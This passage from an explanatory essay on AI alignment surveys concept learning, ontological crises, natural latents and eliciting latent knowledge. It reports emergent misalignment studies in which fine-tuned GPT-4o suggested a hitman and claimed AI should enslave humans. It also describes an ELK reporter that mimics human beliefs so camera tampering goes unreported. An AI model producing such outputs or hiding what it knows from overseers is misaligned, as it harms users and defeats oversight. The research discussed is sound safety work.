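So far the features have stayed fixed while training changed their weights. Training can also change the features. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, trained an agent to play Atari games using readable rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". The rules were fixed, but the agent had to learn what "left of" meant. Each concept was a small neural network that took the player's position relative to an object and returned a number between 0 and 1. Training minimised

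$$L=L_{\text{game}}+\Big(1-\gamma\,\frac{t}{T}\Big)\,c\,L_{\text{concept}}.$$

The first term is the usual one for earning reward. The second measures how far each concept is from a general definition written by a language model. The constant $c$ sets how much that definition counts, and $\gamma$ sets how far its influence fades between the first training step and the last, $T$.

In *Kangaroo*, where the player climbs ladders to reach a child at the top, agents had to depart from the general definition because a player on another floor may be to the left of a ladder on the screen but unable to reach it by walking right. On a simplified version of the game, agents that used the general definitions unchanged scored about 900 to 1,100 points, and agents that learned concepts from reward alone scored about 1,300. Agents that used both the general definitions and reward scored 3,500 to 3,600,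 close to the 3,683 scored by an agent with concepts handwritten by experts.

But reward also distorted some concepts. In some agents, "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform, even when the ladder was on a lower floor. Shindo and colleagues think this is probably because reaching the top gives far more reward than anything else. "Left of ladder" sometimes responded to a ladder on a different platform. The evidence is a handful of pictures of individual agents, with no count of how often these errors occur. Shindo and colleagues report that such errors typically appear when $c$ is too low.

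The lean towards the top came from training, not from noise in the reward, which the game calculates exactly. The agent still had a concept labelled "on ladder", and the rules that used it still read sensibly, but part of the concept had come to mean "near the big reward". Developers who build reward models on named concepts therefore can't assume that a concept still matches its name after training.

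### Fine-tuning that spreads beyond the lesson

Fine-tuning on examples needs no reward model, but examples can be as ambiguous as votes about what the model should learn. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It told one user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans.

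After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, as judged by another model, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate depends heavily on the questions, and was 6% for GPT-4o on a wider set of 48. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) later found that training on insecure code made models from four families less aligned, including the much larger Qwen3.5.

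Noise is a poor explanation, because the examples were consistent and the model learned what they had in common. Narrow data are part of the explanation, since every example was about code and nothing in the training showed how the model should talk about husbands. But the researchers also trained models on secure code, and those equally narrow examples didn't have this effect. Narrow data can explain how the model's behavior could change outside code, but not why it changed in this way. To explain that, we have to look at how the model groups insecure code with other things.

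### A human category or an alien one?

The model may be applying a category people also use. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a stranger's code is probably a bad person, and may well give bad advice about marriage too. Betley and colleagues tested this by changing the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The code was the same, but the broad misalignment did not appear. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. They also cite work in which researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that grew stronger during training on insecure code and then became active on unrelated questions.

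Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. The model read the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the text didn't change, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. Nadaf did this in four unrelated subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The sets of directions from different areas overlapped by 0.51, on a scale where unrelated sets would score 0.0008 and identical sets 1. Adding the shared directions to the untouched model made up to 45% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

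Harmless data can have similar effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) as finding that training on outdated bird names could shift the identity a model adopts. Old bird names mostly occur in old books, so most people would understand why a model trained on them could start to write like the author of an old book. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* itself reports that training on a narrow political stance can give a model a broad ideology. People make that inference too, since someone's view on one political issue often predicts their views on others.

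The other possibility is that the model generalises in a way no person would. The best evidence for this comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which used models' activations before any harmful training to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the training examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answer after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before the training, the models showed almost no such pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

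The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the support for the theory. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the correlation at the layer where it was strongest, though they found the pattern at many layers. In three of their four datasets, the questions closest to the training examples were also the most open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer.

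Their other tests are harder to reconcile with a human category. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, although a person's opinion of the speaker would hardly depend on the format. They also added a few random characters or word fragments to the end of each question. Across 200 such endings, a question's average harm score varied by roughly 50 to 75 points out of 100. Some of that range is due to chance, because the highest and lowest of 200 averages will differ anyway, but a person would ignore the random endings. Other researchers produced emergent misalignment by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which few people would take as a sign of malice.

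Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. One of their arguments is that when they instructed a model to be evil, its harmfulness did not depend on distance from the training data. That is true on average, with a correlation of −0.08 between harmfulness and distance, but the four models differed widely. In Olmo the correlation was −0.66 for the instruction and −0.65 for fine-tuning, so the two looked much the same in that model.

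Li and colleagues' results contradict Nadaf's less than they seem to. Li and colleagues found that the direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but unrelated in a model trained on insecure code. The three misaligned models that Nadaf compared had all been trained on bad advice, so both studies found a shared direction among models of that kind.

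A model's description of itself doesn't settle the matter either. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that some misaligned models described themselves as aligned and rejected their own harmful answers. This might mean the models have no coherent character, but it also fits a character people already know, the villain who claims to be decent.

The two readings can both be partly right. The control with the teaching class is hard to explain unless the model represents something like bad intent. But the tests with rewritten examples and random endings are hard to explain if it represents bad intent as people do. The model seems to have a concept close to "malicious character" whose boundary depends partly on format and wording. This resembles the disagreement between the robot and its owner about empty cups. Whichever reading is right, the trainers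 meant to teach a way of writing code, but the model grouped it with ways of harming people.

### Removing a concept during training

If a model applies a lesson too broadly because of how it groups things, developers could block that grouping during training. In concept ablation fine-tuning, researchers identify the directions in a model's activations that represent an unwanted concept and delete them at every training step, so the model has to learn the task without that concept. Betley and colleagues cite work by Casademunt and colleagues as evidence that suppressing such activations can substantially reduce emergent misalignment.

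When Nadaf deleted the persona directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But deleting the persona directions also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf points out that he measured the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment with the same alignment score, so the two results are not independent. Even so, the trainers may have separate concepts for a particular kind of bad advice and for bad character, while the model has something closer to a single concept. In that case, removing the bad character would also remove the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach.

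The timing and method of the intervention also matter. When Nadaf deleted the directions from a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment went away. He also cites an experiment on a smaller model where researchers pushed the activations away from the persona during training instead of deleting it, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. These results come from a few models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

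Retraining on good examples is simpler, but it can leave the connection in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. With enough good examples, the models passed the standard tests, but they still occasionally gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks. A developer would discover this only by testing such prompts.

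## Can values stated in one set of concepts be carried over into another?

Reward gave some of the Atari agents a distorted concept of "on ladder", but their list of concepts stayed the same throughout training. An agent that goes on learning may replace the whole list. It then has to work out what any goal stated in the old concepts means in the new ones. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

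His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. This goal is easy to define in terms of how atoms move. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them.

De Blanc rejects defining the goal by what the agent's sensors report. This would avoid the problem, because the sensors stay the same when the model changes. But people care about the temperature, and an agent whose goal is only a certain thermometer reading may tamper with the thermometer.

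### Mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal instead. Suppose $U$ gives the value of each state in the old model, and a map $\phi$ assigns each state in the new model a probability distribution over the old states it might correspond to. The value of a new state, given by $U\phi$, is then the average value of those old states, weighted by probability.

To choose $\phi$, he requires that each model can stand in for the other. Both models have a finite list of states. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives what the sensors show in each state. With the subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, he wants

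$$\phi^{-1}T_0^x\,\phi\approx T_1^x,\qquad A_0\,\phi\approx A_1 .$$

The first condition, read from right to left, translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict what action $x$ will do, and translates the prediction back. The second requires the two models to expect the same sensor readings. The map $\phi^{-1}$ goes from old states to new ones and doesn't have to be an exact inverse. Two more conditions require the same in the other direction, and a search program adjusts both maps to make all the approximations as close as possible.

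In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches gave, after rounding,

$$\phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\0&1&0.5&0&0\\0&0&0.5&1&0\\0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

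Each column is a cell of the new corridor and each row a cell of the old one. The ends of the two corridors correspond, and the new middle cell is equally likely to correspond to either of the old inner cells. Only the right end of the new corridor has any value, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two end cells, but the new middle cell is recovered only 28% of the time, because a model with four states can't represent five states separately.

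The example also shows that the method can miss what a person wanted. The last cell of the old corridor was both the right end and three steps from the left end. In the new corridor, those are different cells. De Blanc mentions the "three steps from the left" reading but finds it a stretch, and his method maps the old cell to the right end because the agent's sensors can detect that end. If the person had wanted the agent to stand three steps from a door on the left, the translation would be wrong, and nothing in either model would reveal the mistake.

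De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also needs a complete list of states for both models, which nobody has for a neural network, let alone a person.

### Valuing things that exist only in a model

A learner can face the same difficulty even if its own model never changes, because the person whose values it is learning has a different one. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth starts with latent variables, the parts of a model that explain what someone observes but are not observed directly. People see colours and shapes, and infer trees, cars and other people's moods. Their values are mostly about the things they infer, and they care how those things really are. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to have a happy life, even though she will never find out whether the friend does.

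Suppose an AI tries to choose the action $a$ that is best by a person's values. It has to maximise

$$E_M\big[u(\Lambda)\mid a\big],$$

where $u$ is her utility function, $\Lambda$ stands for the latent variables she cares about, and $M$ is the model used to predict what the action will do. If $M$ is her model, the predictions may be poor. If $M$ is the AI's model, it may contain nothing that corresponds to $\Lambda$. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She doesn't merely want to believe that the ghosts are happy, and an AI with an accurate model of the world has no ghosts to make happy.

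The obvious ways around this all have problems. If the AI shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them, a world with an unreported genocide may look just like a world without one. The AI may even learn that she wants killings kept quiet, if she ranks a world low only when mass graves appear in the news. If it asks her to rank its actions instead, she has to predict their consequences, and some actions may not fit into her model at all. Wentworth gives the example of asking a premodern person about genetic engineering. The AI also can't learn everything by watching her, because she may care about people whom none of her choices will ever affect.

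Some latent variables correspond to something outside the model. For example, trees occur in many places, and examining one gives information about the others, so Wentworth expects even an alien with a very different model to notice the pattern. The problem is to determine which variables have such counterparts and what those counterparts are.

The first comment on *The Pointers Problem* objects to imposing a general rule from outside for matching a person's concepts to the AI's. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, she will reject its plans even if it has her utility function right. If she does trust the AI's model, then a system that works from her beliefs will use the model's predictions anyway. The commenter adds that people have plenty of practice giving up things they valued that turned out not to exist, and that an AI should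 learn how they would want to handle such a discovery.

This reply is sensible, but it gives the learner more to work out. A woman who leaves food out for her grandmother's ghost might stop when she learns that there are no ghosts, or she might carry on in her grandmother's memory. Until then, her behaviour is the same in either case.

### Same predictions, different concepts

Two agents can have different concepts even when both predict the world perfectly, unlike a person who believes in ghosts, who is wrong about the world. Quine argued that two theories may agree about every possible observation while describing the world in entirely different terms.

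Here is an invented example. One agent believes that a coin has a fixed bias, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Another agent has no concept of bias. It believes that after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the chance of heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

These agents agree on the probability of every possible sequence of flips. After a single head, for instance, both expect another head with probability 2/3. No experiment with the coin could show that one is right and the other wrong. But if the first agent wants the coin to be fair, the second has no variable for fairness.

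In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. They look for conditions under which the first agent can be certain that its latent variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's model looks like.

Their answer uses two properties. A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if they are independent once we know it:

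$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The bias of a coin mediates between two batches of flips, which means that anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch by looking at the first.

A variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if we can work it out from either part alone:

$$\Lambda'=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent is a variable that we can work out from any small part of a system and that, once known, leaves the parts approximately independent of each other. The colour of a red bicycle in a close-up photograph illustrates the first property, because any small patch of the frame is enough to tell us the colour.

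### When must a translation exist?

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. When the conditions hold exactly, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the mediator $\Lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both always equal $\Lambda'$, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So once we know $\Lambda$, $\Lambda'$ can have only one value.

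Suppose the first agent's variable is a natural latent, and the second agent has any set of latent variables that fully explains how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related. That set is a mediator, so it determines the first agent's variable, and a translation exists.

The converse also holds. The second agent might use the raw data $X_1$ as its latent variable, since $X_1$ trivially explains everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, or it might use $X_2$. To translate in both cases, the first agent's variable must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also a function of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the only mediating variables certain to translate into every such model.

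The standard example is two distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so given the temperature, the detailed states of the two chunks are nearly independent, which means temperature also mediates. This offers some hope for de Blanc's agent. Its new physics may have no atoms, but if that physics explains why distant parts of the gas give the same reading, it must contain the information needed to find the temperature.

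We can reconcile the two agents with the coin in the same way. A single pair of flips has no natural latent. All four outcomes are possible, so the only thing we could work out with certainty from either flip alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the flips tend to match. With two batches of 1,000 flips, we can estimate the bias from either batch to within about three percentage points. The agent without a concept of bias still has to keep track of the number of heads in the first batch to predict the second, and dividing that number by 1,000 gives a good estimate of the bias.

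Wentworth and Lorell prove that the theorem tolerates small errors in the two conditions, and they calculate the error for a coin like this one. They ask whether most of the flips in a batch were heads. If we see only the other batch, we have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no question we know nothing about. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

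For value learning, the first theorem may be more useful than the second. Its proof requires only that the person's concept be redundant, and the mediation can come from the AI's model. For example, a person can recognise a banknote from either half, but their concept of a banknote doesn't explain everything about how the halves are related, such as the matching serial numbers. A robot whose model fully explains how the halves are related must therefore be able to distinguish banknotes from receipts, even if its reward doesn't depend on the difference.

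Rubbish is harder to express in the robot's concepts, because the robot's owner defines it by whether anybody still wants the thing. She may need one crumpled receipt to return a jumper and have no use for another, and the receipts themselves don't show which is which. Her messages, and what she says when she can't find the receipt, may contain that information, but the robot then has to model those as well.

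### What the theorem assumes

Both agents must make the same predictions about the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped that approximate agreement would be enough, but in *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* they found a counterexample. Roughly, two agents give some probability to the same two theories, but each is almost certain of a different one. About 50 bits of evidence would turn one agent's view into the other's, which can be small compared with the information in what they are modelling. Their natural latents can still be very different.

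A later result, *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, partly repairs this. Suppose a bank averages several models of share prices, and "market conditions" is a natural latent for the average. If it stays a natural latent however the bank weights the models, it is also a natural latent for each model separately. It won't pass this test if one of the models returns random prices, because putting more weight on that model destroys the pattern. A person could use the same test on a concept she values, but only across the theories she can already write down, and a more capable AI might adopt a theory that isn't among them.

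A natural latent also doesn't always exist, as the pair of coin flips shows. An exact one exists only if the two parts satisfy some fixed constraint and are otherwise independent. Without a natural latent, a concept may still translate into the concepts of a particular AI, but there is no guarantee that covers every possible AI.

Where the guarantee does apply, it doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be or provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. For a developer with a trained network, working out the equivalent matches may take most of the effort.

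### Covering one person's concepts

A developer doesn't need a concept that translates into every possible model. She needs one person's concepts to translate into one AI's, and Lang and Forré prove a result for that case. In their framework, the matrix $\Lambda$ gives the actual features of each behaviour and $E$ gives what the person believes about each observation. The AI has its own features, with matrices $\hat\Lambda$ and $\hat E$. Its model covers hers if, for every list of weights $v$ that she might have, there is a list $\hat v$ that the AI's model allows with

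$$\hat\Lambda\hat v=\Lambda v,\qquad \hat E\hat v=Ev .$$

Whatever her values are, the AI's features can then reproduce both the true value of every behaviour and every rating she would give. If the AI's model also leaves no ambiguity, any weights that reproduce her ratings give the correct value to every behaviour, even if nobody knows what her features are.

Covering is certain if a single matrix $\Psi$ translates the AI's features into hers. It has to work for what actually happens and for what she believes:

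$$\Psi\hat\lambda(\xi)=\lambda(\xi),\qquad \Psi\hat\epsilon(o)=\epsilon(o).$$

For the reviewer who missed a vulnerability, $\Psi$ must turn the AI's description of the code into "vulnerable" and its description of what she believed into "not vulnerable", which requires more than an accurate model of the code.

The robot with separate concepts for dry and wet rubbish has a model that covers its owner's. Under her concepts, a single rating for clearing a tissue would also determine the value of clearing an apple core, but under the robot's it would not. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the person's own.

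Knowing in advance that the robot's two weights are equal would remove the extra ambiguity. Lang and Forré give a similar example, in which a robot hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The person rating it doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored. She watches from below, so some mirror-image scenes look the same to her. A model that treats every position as different could reward pressing the button in one scene, penalise it in the mirror image, and still fit all her ratings. Requiring the model to give rotated and mirrored scenes equal value removes the ambiguity.

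Adding features to an AI's model makes it more likely to cover a person's concepts, but it also adds weights that the person's feedback has to determine. A developer can calculate whether a model they have written down is free of ambiguity, but they can't directly check whether it covers the person's concepts without a list of them.

The translation also has to be linear. Suppose the owner wants mugs in the kitchen and pillows in the bedroom. If the robot has one feature for whether an object is a mug or a pillow and another for whether it is in the kitchen or the bedroom, no weighted sum of the two can separate the misplaced objects from the correctly placed ones. The robot would need a feature for the combination of object and room. Lang and Forré find sparse autoencoders encouraging, since these also rely on a linear map. They suggest building covering models from large pretrained networks,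 but leave this for others to test.

### Are the concepts people care about natural?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that most human concepts would translate faithfully into a capable AI's concepts, without the translation being enormously long. Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence favours substantial convergence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and different networks partly converge on the same representations.

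Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of current approaches to AI safety, has argued that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would follow from an extreme version of this claim, in which a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the AI. Nobody could then give the AI human values, or even get it to follow instructions as intended, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would use its own concept of "human", and might replace people with something that fitted the concept and used fewer resources. Research into the AI's internal features would find only rough correlations with human concepts, and these would fail in new situations.

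Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10–20%. He also says the extreme version simplifies what Yudkowsky expects. The more realistic worry is that the translation exists but is long, so developers would need great precision to instil it.

Yudkowsky's reply is more moderate than the quotation suggests. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because they help predict the natural world. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they concern action, and most when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand". An AI without anything like human effort might have several categories describing which methods work on a problem, but none that matches what people call easy. He considers human values heavily reflective. He also guesses that he and Wentworth disagree mostly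 about whether current training methods can reliably aim an AI at any target, even one it can represent. Wentworth doubts that this is their main disagreement, since he doesn't expect those methods to do so either.

Another participant answers that an AI has to predict what people do, which depends on their values. It would therefore be efficient for the AI to represent those values explicitly, including the ones people fail to live up to or can't quite express. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps someone predict the mistakes students will make. The participant doesn't expect the AI to share the values it represents.

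This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would have no counterpart for "easy to understand". What people find easy shows up in how long they take, where they go wrong and what they say afterwards. The concept is close to redundant if each of these signs reveals roughly the same thing, and then a model that explains how the signs are related must contain it, even if the AI finds different things easy. But the argument only works if the signs agree, and for many values they don't. Another commenter points out that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that a couple had never been married, while others would say that they had. An AI could learn both concepts of marriage perfectly and still not know which one a speaker would want it to use.

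### Do people extend concepts by their values?

New situations require people to extend the concepts they have now, which Stuart Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that some extensions are trivial, since a car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car. After an extreme change of ontology, it can be unclear how to extend a concept.

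Some researchers have hoped to avoid having an AI learn values by teaching it only human concepts. The AI would answer factual questions about a plan, such as whether a diamond would still be in its vault, and people would judge the plan by their own values. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that this can't work in situations far from the training examples. People change their concepts when they meet something sufficiently new, and how they change them depends on what they want, which a set of factual answers doesn't include.

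Alex Flint and colleagues give a real case in *Implications of automated ontology identification*. The organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, for both legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have put this pilot in either group, and they chose according to their goals. The newcomer belonged with the licensed pilots if the organisers cared mainly about safety, but not if they cared mainly about, say, insurance. Every earlier use of "licensed" had fitted both purposes, just as going right and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward in CoinRun.

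The underlying idea is older. Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2019), an essay series begun in 2015, treats concepts as tools for achieving our values. The philosopher John Dupré argues in *Disorder* (2025) that nature allows many classifications, and that the ones people adopt typically depend on their values.

Flint and colleagues try to prove this point. They consider a method that learns a concept from easy cases, never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the examples. We can add that case to the examples and run the method again. If each round finds something new, the process ends only when it has answered every case, including those in which people would have to rethink the concept. They doubt that a narrow set of factual answers could contain enough information for this. A method that stopped before reaching those cases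 would have to recognise when people would want to revise the concept, and they argue that this also requires knowledge of people's values. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that such a method is impossible.

One commenter objects to the essay's assumption that every round succeeds, which presupposes that the first examples contain all the information needed. Another objects to its demand for certainty. If each new answer is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a mistake is only 37%, so a sensible method would lose confidence as it moved away from the original examples. A third notes that the essay is at first limited to questions with clear answers but later includes cases in which the question no longer has a clear meaning.

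The most practical reply is that the AI doesn't have to answer such questions, because it can call a case ambiguous and prefer plans in which the diamond is clearly safe. In the paragliding example, it could notice that experience and licences had always gone together and refuse to judge a pilot who has only one of them. Flint answers, in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, that the AI would still need to know which changes matter. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs would look normal, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond does no harm, and neither does turning a dog around. An AI that refused to judge any unfamiliar change would be safe but of little use.

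The dog is a weaker example than the pilot. An AI that knew enough biology could predict that the dog would starve, and most people already use "healthy" in a way that excludes an animal that can't digest anything. Once they learned that fact, they would have hardly anything new to decide about the word. The organisers, however, couldn't work out what to do just by learning more about the pilot. To help them, the AI would need to notice that their reasons for caring about licences now supported different decisions, and then ask which reason mattered more. It could do this without knowing all their values.

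## Will a model trained on human answers report what it knows?

Training may not teach an AI to translate its concepts into a person's, even if a translation exists. Developers can train a model to answer questions in human terms, but only on questions whose answers they can check. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get such a model to report what it knows when nobody can check its answers.

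In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans whose videos look good to them. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor probably had to infer that somebody would tamper with the camera, so the information should be somewhere in its activations.

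To extract this information, developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of these cases. A direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's model and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

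The two reporters give identical answers on every training case that people label correctly, so those labels can't distinguish between them. When people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes. Researchers could resolve a similar ambiguity in CoinRun by moving the coin, but here the two reporters differ only on cases that people get wrong.

### When the honest answer is the more complicated one

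Christiano had earlier stated the difficulty formally. A person's model of the world contains a set of possible histories $s$, a probability distribution $P$ over them, and a function $O$ that gives what the camera would show in each. The AI's model has its own histories $s'$, with $P'$ and $O'$. Both see the same video $\omega$. A person who reasons perfectly would answer a question $q$ with

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big),$$

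where the function Answer turns her beliefs into a reply. The answer we want starts from the AI's beliefs instead:

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c\big(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega)\big)\big).$$

The map $c$ translates histories in the AI's model into histories in the person's. If both use the same concepts, $c$ changes nothing and does not need to be specified. If their concepts differ, the direct translator has to contain $c$, while the human simulator needs only $P$ and $O$.

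A direct translator can be short even when the person and the predictor use different concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person with a single variable for where the diamond is, which takes values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A translator can search the points for the diamond and look up which of the person's values applies. But if the predictor's model consists of molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer makes the translator longer. The human simulator stays the same size because the person's model hasn't changed. A penalty on complexity might therefore select the direct translator for a small predictor and the human simulator for a large one.

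The map also loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't, she learns that somebody keeps coughing but not why. Christiano was less worried about this than about corrupted observations. He argued that events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people do understand, and that an honest reporter could describe those consequences.

Christiano also suggested a way to tell the two reporters apart. Suppose someone has hacked a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. The human simulator reports a cat. If the hack is changed slightly so that a human would notice it, the simulator's answer jumps to "hacked", while the direct translator answers "hacked" in both cases. Training could penalise such jumps, but he found no good way to define a small change inside a model whose concepts nobody has worked out.

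### Two strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples don't show that a method would usually fail.

One proposal is to use labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

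But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would catch every trick a human operator could devise. It would still miss an attack based on something no person has a concept of, such as an effect in transistors that depends on unfamiliar physics.

Developers could teach people the missing concepts, using AI assistants to speed up the science. However, training a network may discover regularities with much less computation than any process people can follow, so a predictor given the same amount of computation could still have concepts that people lack. Developers might instead search for the model of the world that would let people predict the videos best, and have people adopt it. But that model may have no variable for diamonds or robbers, in which case people using it could predict every video without being able to label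 any of them.

Another proposal is to penalise computation. This should favour the direct translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already computed, over the human simulator, which has to work through the person's whole model to answer even one question. The penalty fails if the training cases are easy to reason about in human terms, because the simulator then needs only limited computation, while the translator's computation grows with the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the others, because well-chosen training questions might make simulation require enough computation for the penalty to work.

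### What the impossibility theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. They have separate kinds of node for chance events, an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. In one example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

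An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable $Y$ that the question is about. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess. If $M^A$ is the agent's model of the world and $\text{pa}^D$ is the information it has when it decides, the answer $y$ is honest when, for every alternative $\hat y$,

$$P_{M^A}(Y=y\mid \text{pa}^D)\;\ge\;P_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid \text{pa}^D).$$

A football referee might trust linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest, because he believes what he says, but not truthful, because it is false. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore seems like a reasonable way to get honest ones.

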